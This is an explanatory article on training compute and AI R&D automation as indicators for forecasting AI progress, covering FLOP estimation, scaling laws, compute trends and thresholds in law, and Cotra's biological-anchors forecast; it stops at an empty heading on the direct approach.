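# Training compute and AI R&amp;D automation as indicators for forecasting AI progress

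## What the indicators measure and how they are connected

Forecasters of AI progress estimate how soon AI systems will reach a given level of ability and whether the pace of progress is changing. Most of the indicators they use measure either training compute, which is the total amount of computation used to produce a single model, or AI R&D automation, which is the extent to which AI systems do work that human AI researchers and engineers used to do. The two are connected because developing a new model takes both computation and research, and current models now do part of the research.

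### From money to capability

Developers need money to buy the chips that train large models. According to Epoch AI's data collection *AI scaling*, Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while the computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Individual developers can expand faster than the chip supply for a while because they started with a modest share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. They cannot outpace the supply indefinitely, which is one reason to track chip production as well as developers' budgets.

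A developer divides its chips among three uses. Some carry out the final training run of a new model and so supply training compute. Others supply R&D compute, which researchers spend on experiments, such as training small models to see whether an idea works. The rest supply inference compute, the computation a trained model uses when it runs, whether for customers or for the developer's own staff. A spending total does not reveal this split, and the split matters, because a company that moves chips from customers to experiments can speed up its research without spending another dollar. Anthropic, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, includes the allocation of compute among three things it wants the public to be able to track. (The other two are how much of AI R&D is the work of AI, and how well people oversee what AI agents do.)

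Research needs people as well as chips. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, divide the labor roughly into the work of research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve compute, and that of research engineers, who write the code, keep experiments from crashing and assemble datasets. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains, researchers without chips cannot find out which of their ideas work, and chips without researchers have nothing worth running. He expresses the dependence with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

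software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling labor alone would then multiply the pace of progress by 2^0.55, an increase of about 46%, and doubling both inputs would double it. The exponents are rough estimates, and doubling both inputs may not actually double the pace. Two research teams may do the same work, as Trammell (2026) observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, and a second copy of a discovery, unlike a second factory, is worth almost nothing.

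Better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If developers can reach the same score on a benchmark, a standard test for models, with half the training compute they needed last year, the new methods amount to a compute multiplier of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats overall capability as the product of compute multipliers and training compute, a quantity that forecasters call effective compute.

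More capable AI in turn adds to research labor, which yields better methods and still more capable AI. Toner and colleagues found that leading AI companies use their newest models for research before releasing them to the public. One workshop participant, an employee of such a company, described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. If each round of improvement also makes the next one faster, the process is recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves that term for an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and states that this has not happened yet. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on how large the effect is at each step, so economists and forecasters model it with equations.

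### FLOP and scaling laws

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of chips.

For language models a short rule gives the total to a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

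Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments on which it trains. The 6 comes from the mechanics of training. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore takes

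6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

These are the figures for Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind presented in 2022. The rule covers training on text but not reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Reinforcement learning therefore has to be counted separately.

Training compute became attractive to forecasters because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation to train it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured such curves for language models in 2020 and found that error shrank roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and each further 11% cut requires another tenfold increase. Because the curve was smooth over several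 orders of magnitude, forecasters could estimate the next model's compute from budgets and chip prices, then use the curve to predict its likely error before anyone had trained it. Outsiders could make the same calculation if the developer disclosed the fitted curve's two constants.

That error measures how well a model predicts text, but most people want to forecast what models can do, and no point on the curve marks when a model becomes able to do an accountant's or a researcher's job. Better methods also change how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Before Chinchilla, DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, which by the same rule took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla needed only slightly more and clearly outperformed Gopher, because Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had worked out a better balance between the size of the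 model and the amount of text. A FLOP count is therefore informative about capability only alongside some account of how well the developer used the compute. The broad pattern has still held up, and Epoch AI describes more compute, power and data as having consistently led to better performance.

### Automation, uplift and acceleration

People who say AI is "automating research" may mean any of four quantities, which can differ widely at the same company in the same month. Training compute indicators are mostly free of this ambiguity.

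One measure of AI R&D automation is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Researchers estimate it by testing whether models can fix software, run machine-learning experiments and reproduce published papers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarizes such results as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark tasks are tidier than real research, which involves ambiguous goals, messy feedback and coordination with other people's projects. High scores therefore show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

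The share of tasks that AI does in practice can differ from the share it could do well, since a company may be slow to hand over work that its models could do, or may hand over work that they do badly. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the best-known figure of this kind. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the underlying scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, and it did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's research could therefore be described as 0%, about 26% or over 90% automated, depending on which level of the scale counts as automated.

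Labor uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what researchers get done per unit of time. Cotra points out that an uplift of ten is closer to giving each researcher ten working days per calendar day than to giving each one a team of ten, because ten people working together rarely accomplish ten times as much as one.

Finally, progress acceleration measures the output of the whole chain, namely how much faster capabilities improve than they did in some earlier period. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

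The first three can differ widely. For example, a project might take a person 100 hours, 90 of them spent on tasks that AI can do three times as fast.

- Without AI: 90 + 10 = 100 hours.
- With AI: 90 ÷ 3 + 10 = 40 hours.

The work is 90% automated and goes 2.5 times as fast. It could go at most ten times as fast, and only if AI did its part instantly and nobody spent time checking the result. The gap between the share of work automated and the speedup is even wider for code. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would probably be less than twice as productive, reasoning that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

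Estimates differ on how much a given labor uplift accelerates progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a labor uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. With R&D compute held fixed, Greenblatt's formula then gives research that is 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. By the same formula, Kwa finds that doubling the speed of research would take a labor uplift of about 3.5, which he thinks basically requires AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

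Cotra's requirement is higher because she considers overall capability, which also depends on training compute. Suppose that growth in compute and improvement in methods each supply half of the yearly gain. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. She puts the required factor at 2 to 3, allowing for some of the speedup to come from elsewhere. If labor and experiments matter equally in finding new methods, the labor uplift must be the square of that factor, or 4 to 9. She then raises this estimate because ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and settles on perhaps 10, with wide uncertainty.

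Anthropic once gave a far higher figure. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the company estimated in the spring of 2026 that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. The post takes that to mean an uplift of about 40 and objects that this would do much more than double the pace. A better survey of researchers would not settle the disagreement, which is mostly about how uplift translates into overall progress, and in particular how much a shortage of R&D compute limits researchers who have suddenly become much faster.

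### What makes an indicator useful

Forecasters can observe computation more easily than research automation. Chips, data centers and power plants are large and expensive, and outsiders can track them. Research automation happens inside a few companies, and Toner and colleagues describe the evidence about it as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Giving evaluators access to internal data does not fully solve the problem. METR's evaluators had such access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

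A leading indicator moves before the thing being forecast, and a lagging one moves after it. Data center construction is a leading indicator because companies must build data centers before they can train models in them, and Epoch AI can already chart the largest sites through 2028. Chan and colleagues also class tests of research ability as leading indicators, because models usually have to be able to do a task before a company can rely on them for it. Progress acceleration is a lagging indicator. It takes months of new models to establish that progress has sped up, so any warning comes late. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, therefore recommends better staff surveys and evidence that would appear earlier.

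An early and visible indicator is still of little use if it tracks the wrong thing. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best models' scores on its index of general capability began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. A new training method can apparently speed up progress sharply, so an acceleration is weak evidence of AI R&D automation unless someone has ruled out the other causes. Tests also saturate when the best models score near the top. The test then no longer distinguishes between those models, and progress seems to stop even if they are still improving.

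Indicators differ in how easily a company can improve them without improving what they are meant to measure. Lines of code are easy to inflate because AI can write verbose code as readily as useful code. Benchmark questions drawn from public sources can leak into training data, and Chan and colleagues note that companies may publish strong results and leave out weak ones. Anthropic's 26% figure rests on Claude's ratings of how much Claude had done, which are not necessarily biased but need an outside check. Training compute is harder to inflate because somebody has to pay for it, though a developer can decline to disclose it. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several measures together. One flawed test would be unlikely to explain high scores that coincided with a shift of compute toward the company's own use of AI and a change in how its researchers spend their time.

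## Counting the computation used to train models

### The historical series

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which most researchers cite as *AI and Compute*, provided the first widely used series of training compute figures. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published it in 2018. It covered 15 systems, the earliest being AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the largest AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. Over that period, the compute used to train the largest systems grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip performance, is often given an 18-month doubling time. At that rate, compute would have grown only twelvefold, according to a passage of the original post preserved by the research group AI Impacts. Chips improved, but most of the growth came because researchers found ways to use many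 more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

OpenAI's trend was fragile because it relied on only fifteen systems, and it soon seemed to stop. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and the analyst Alex Lyzhov concluded that the doubling time had grown to more than two years. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) explained the contradiction with a larger dataset of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months. As deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) spread after 2010, the doubling time fell to about six months. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began a separate line of models that used roughly 100 times as much compute as other models at the time, and compute in this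 group doubled about every ten months. OpenAI's series began with ordinary models and ended with these very large ones, so the gap between the two groups looked like faster growth.

The division into eras is open to dispute. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical rule, and the ten-month figure is based on only 16 models. But extrapolations depended heavily on which trend was used. If training compute had kept growing tenfold a year after AlphaGo Zero, the largest model of September 2026 would have taken about 10^32 FLOP to train, more than 100,000 times the highest estimate for any real model.

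Some of the same researchers went on to build Epoch AI's public database. By May 2024 they had three times as many estimates, and Epoch AI recommended 4- to 5-fold a year to summarize recent growth in training compute. For "notable" models, which include highly cited, record-setting and widely used ones, it found 4.1-fold growth a year since 2010. The estimate for frontier models, those among the ten largest by compute when they came out, depends more on the method. A single trend from 2010 gives 5.3-fold a year. Allowing for a slowdown around 2018 gives 4.2-fold a year since then, and including two versions of AlphaGo that Epoch AI had excluded as outliers lowers that to 3.3-fold.

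Epoch AI also checked its growth rate against existing models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Growth of 4-fold a year from there gives 4 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, and 5-fold gives 8 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra took 5 × 10^25. This test is easier than a real forecast because the data behind the rate included Gemini Ultra. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models, and so would have predicted between about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

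| Series | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 large systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI, notable models | 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
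| Epoch AI, frontier after the slowdown | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |

*Trends in AI*, which Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6-fold a year. The largest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data, which charts data from Epoch AI's database, reported that record in December.

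The highest estimate of training compute has recently grown more slowly than the trend. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, and the highest estimate only doubled in the next 19 months. At 5-fold a year, it would have risen about 13-fold. Either growth has slowed or the database is missing larger runs, and the public data are insufficient to tell which because many of the newest leading models have no estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes in a footnote that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The 5-fold rate is therefore well supported until about early 2025 and much less certain after that.

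### Estimating a single run

OpenAI's 2018 analysis introduced the two methods that researchers still use. If a developer publishes a model's design and the amount of training data, anyone can count the operations. The rule of six operations per parameter per token is a shortcut for language models, and for other designs researchers count the work per example. AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps on each image. Each step again counts as two operations and training triples the total, and AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

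0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed of each chip × utilization.

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. AlexNet's developers reported training it on two graphics chips for five to six days. With a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip and OpenAI's usual assumption of 33% utilization, the total is about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP, almost the same as the direct count. For a later project, in which a program searched for good network designs, the hardware method gave a result almost 50% higher than the direct count. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

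GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, shows how wide the error can become when the inputs are themselves estimates. Using satellite imagery of a data center in Arizona and other evidence, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. For utilization, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% on the H800, a version of the chip with slower memory and connections. Values near the middle of each range give

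60,000 chips × 1.04 × 10^7 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.25 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Using the low end of every range gives 4.6 × 10^25, and using the high end gives 4.9 × 10^26, more than ten times as much. All three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, though. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If the errors are independent, the 10th to 90th percentile range for the result is roughly 0.75 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, a factor of four. Better information about any one input would narrow this range only modestly.

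Confusing number formats can throw off a compute estimate by a factor of two. H100s work twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists their 8-bit speed as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Applying that speed to a 16-bit run without changing the assumed utilization would double the estimate. Readers cannot always tell from a published figure which format was used. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, and puts the total at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. These figures imply utilization of 57% if the run was in 16-bit arithmetic and 29% if it was in 8-bit. Epoch AI's database counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations the same way, with no adjustment for precision, according to the description in Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*.

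### What developers still disclose

Both methods depend on facts that developers used to publish. In 2018 OpenAI could confirm most of its figures with the researchers who had trained the systems. By about mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it graded its confidence in each. Only nine received the highest grade, and none of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI gave no number for eight of the 33. It estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, based on comments from Anthropic suggesting that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars".

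When the inputs are missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of the hardware estimate above. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which may score higher for a given amount of training compute because they use more compute when they run. Forecasters also cannot use a model whose compute was inferred from its scores as evidence that compute predicts scores.

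By December 2026, about half of the 1,102 notable models in the database had no compute figure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. It instead uses Greenblatt's speculation, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips, that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP to train.

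### What a single figure leaves out

Even an exact count of the operations in a training run would cover a shrinking part of the work. Until 2024, most developers of language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, as for everything after it. This balance changed with reasoning models, because extra reinforcement learning brought large gains for little compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough illustration in which a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million could deliver equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on tasks such as coding, so ranking the two by FLOP would have put them in the wrong order.

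The computation used in reinforcement learning is also harder to count. The model spends much of the run generating attempts at tasks, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume utilization of at most 20%, and at most about 10% in their detailed calculation. An outsider who applied a pre-training utilization figure to a long stretch of reinforcement learning could therefore overstate the FLOP severalfold.

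Synthetic data makes it less clear which compute to count. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that went into the larger one. Past practice has been inconsistent. Most of the compute counted for AlphaGo Zero went into simulating the games it trained on. If a separate model had produced those games, the figure might well have excluded that compute.

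Experiments, failed runs and models that a company never releases do not appear in the figure either, and they cost far more than the final run. Epoch AI estimated from financial figures OpenAI had shown to investors that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference for its own products. The final runs of the models it released cost about $500 million, roughly 10% of the R&D total and 7% of R&D and inference combined. The R&D total is approximate because the financial figures included projections for the last months of the year and Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years.

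Denain and Wu looked for the same pattern at two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million R&D compute budget and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million budget. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from others what works, but Z.ai's share does not. All of these shares are measured in dollars. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of operations.

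Forecasting is harder because the compute used in a model's final training run and the total compute used to develop the model can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

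Inference has been taking a growing share of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, whereas R&D took most of it in 2024. Chips have also improved more at running models than their arithmetic speed suggests. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long, multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold.

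The difference is plausible because agents repeatedly read a long record of what they have done so far and write comparatively little, so a chip's memory speed can matter more than its arithmetic speed. When Epoch AI modeled such use earlier in 2026, it assumed that agents read 25,000 or 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, compared with 8,000 for general use. Counting FLOP/s would thus have understated by almost half the additional agent work the world's chips could support.

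### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have adopted training compute as a measure of scale because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same number to define a "frontier model".

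These laws settle some questions of definition that researchers leave open. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward the total. A legal count can therefore exceed a published estimate for the same model.

More models exceed a fixed compute threshold every year. If the compute used for the largest training run grows 5-fold a year, a threshold set at the level of the largest run falls to 1% of the largest run in less than three years. GPT-6 Astra is already at about 94 times the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP. It estimates the largest run in each future year from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest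 in about the same proportions as in the past. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's database to exceed 10^26 FLOP.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Largest computing cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The projection covers only notable models with a new training run and a compute estimate, and it counts a base model and its later variants once, so regulators could face more models than it projects. They would have to either supervise hundreds of models or keep raising the compute threshold. A capable model trained with relatively little compute, as GPT-5 was, could fall below a higher threshold. Outsiders also have trouble checking which models are covered. Epoch AI found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought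 were below that level but could not confidently rule out.

### How long growth can continue

Training compute has grown because developers have used more chips, used better chips and trained models for longer. Epoch AI attributes 40 to 48% of the growth to the number of chips, depending on how many of the leading models it includes. Each source of growth has a limit, and training time may reach its limit first.

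Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a certain date. A longer run performs more operations but has to start earlier, with older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of length L is proportional to

L × e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. In its update of this calculation, Epoch AI takes methods to improve 3-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, or about 4.05-fold together. That makes g the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4 per year, and the best length about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in the inputs gives an interval from 6 to 14 months. Beyond that length, a developer would do better to wait and start later.

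Frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If that trend continues, they will reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without further lengthening, growth in training compute would slow from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold (5 divided by 1.4). Epoch AI separately estimates that longer runs supplied a third of the growth since 2018, which would leave about 2.9-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several data centers.

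Data centers large enough for much bigger training runs already exist. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. At 25% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, it could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, about three times the current record for a training run. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. But according to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled only every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, and a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Electricity may restrict growth more severely later in the decade. When Epoch AI added up the power that all the training runs in its threshold projection would need in 2030, the total was unreasonably high in the median and aggressive scenarios, so Epoch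 AI reduced the investment it had assumed.

Money is the other constraint. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, counting only the share of the hardware's cost that each run used up. Epoch AI now puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Better chips cannot stop costs from rising, because performance per dollar has improved by only about 49% a year since 2023.

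Epoch AI illustrates how long the leading companies could keep increasing their compute faster than the chip supply grows. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. To keep compute growing 4-fold a year, investment would have to more than double annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If investment leveled off, the stock of chips could still grow for years and each generation of chips would improve on the last, so training compute would probably keep rising, but more slowly than in forecasts based on the past decade.

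## Forecasts that turn training compute into a date

To turn compute trends into a date for advanced AI, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much compute it would take to train such an AI. The forecaster then projects how much compute developers will be able to afford each year and finds the year when that amount reaches the estimate. Early forecasters based this estimate on the speed of the human brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

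These forecasts estimated the cost of a computer fast enough to run a mind, but mostly ignored the cost of finding the program it would run, which modern AI does through training. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, added that cost in a long report on what she called biological anchors.

### The biological anchors

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It does this by estimating when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have such an effect once many copies of it were at work. Cotra warned when she posted the report that many of its inputs were still uncertain and that it might contain errors.

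The estimate starts from the brain. Cotra told Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that a synapse fires about once a second, and she counts each firing as roughly one operation. That puts the brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s, give or take a factor of about 100. It is less clear what it would mean to "train" a brain, so Cotra used six different answers, called anchors.

The lifetime anchor counts what one brain computes while growing up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s the total is about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought this far too low. Models have always needed much more experience than people to learn the same task, and if transformative AI took so little compute, somebody would probably have built it already. Her adjustments raised the median to about 10^28 FLOP. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all our ancestors' nervous systems since the first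 neurons. Cotra assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each computing about as fast as a nematode, a tiny worm. At a few thousand FLOP/s each, the total over a billion years is about 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra gives most of the weight to three neural network anchors. They assume a model that computes about as fast as a brain and use scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one data point. A language model gets feedback after every word it predicts, while a model playing the video game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it gets feedback on whether it won. Cotra calls this delay the effective horizon length, which is different from METR's time horizon.

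The arithmetic for the medium-horizon anchor goes as follows, using figures from *Biological Anchors* (2022), an explainer by the blogger Scott Alexander:

- Cotra assumed that engineers' designs would be less efficient than nature's, so the model needs ten times the brain's computation, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. (A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second.)
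- At about 10 FLOP per parameter, the model has 10^15 parameters.
- Scaling laws from earlier models imply roughly 10^14 data points for a model of that size.
- Each data point lasts between 10^3 and 10^6 subjective seconds. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 3 × 10^4, or nine hours.

10^16 × 10^14 × 3 × 10^4 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, so the model needs less data. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) lists the medians and the weights that Cotra gave them:

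| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part. As a check, she gave all six anchors equal weight. The median date hardly changed, but the probability of transformative AI within five or ten years changed considerably. That probability mattered more to Open Philanthropy than the median, because its spending decisions depended on whether there was a decent chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years.

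### From a requirement to 2050

Cotra then projected what developers could afford. In her model, the most expensive training run of 2025 costs $1 billion, and each dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the largest economy. According to *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), she based this ceiling on projects such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which took about 0.5% of US GDP for four years. She also assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and that better methods halve the compute required about every two to three years, up to a limit that differs by anchor.

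At 3% annual growth, the US economy would be worth about $50 trillion by 2050. One percent of that, $500 billion, would buy about 2 × 10^32 FLOP at about 4 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar, and this would be the largest affordable run. By then, better methods would have cut the medium-horizon requirement by its maximum factor of 1,000, to 3 × 10^31 FLOP, which a developer could afford. The long-horizon requirement would still cost too much, at 10^33 FLOP after its own maximum cut of a factor of 10,000.

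Cotra's full calculation gave an 8% probability of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for very early dates, because regulation and other obstacles could delay it, and too low for late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

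In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had been picturing a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Her main reason for the change was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce the other capabilities. Programming also seemed easier to learn from short-horizon training than science in general, and she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She warned that she might still be updating too slowly, since a large change would make her earlier view look unreasonable.

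### The Direct Approach

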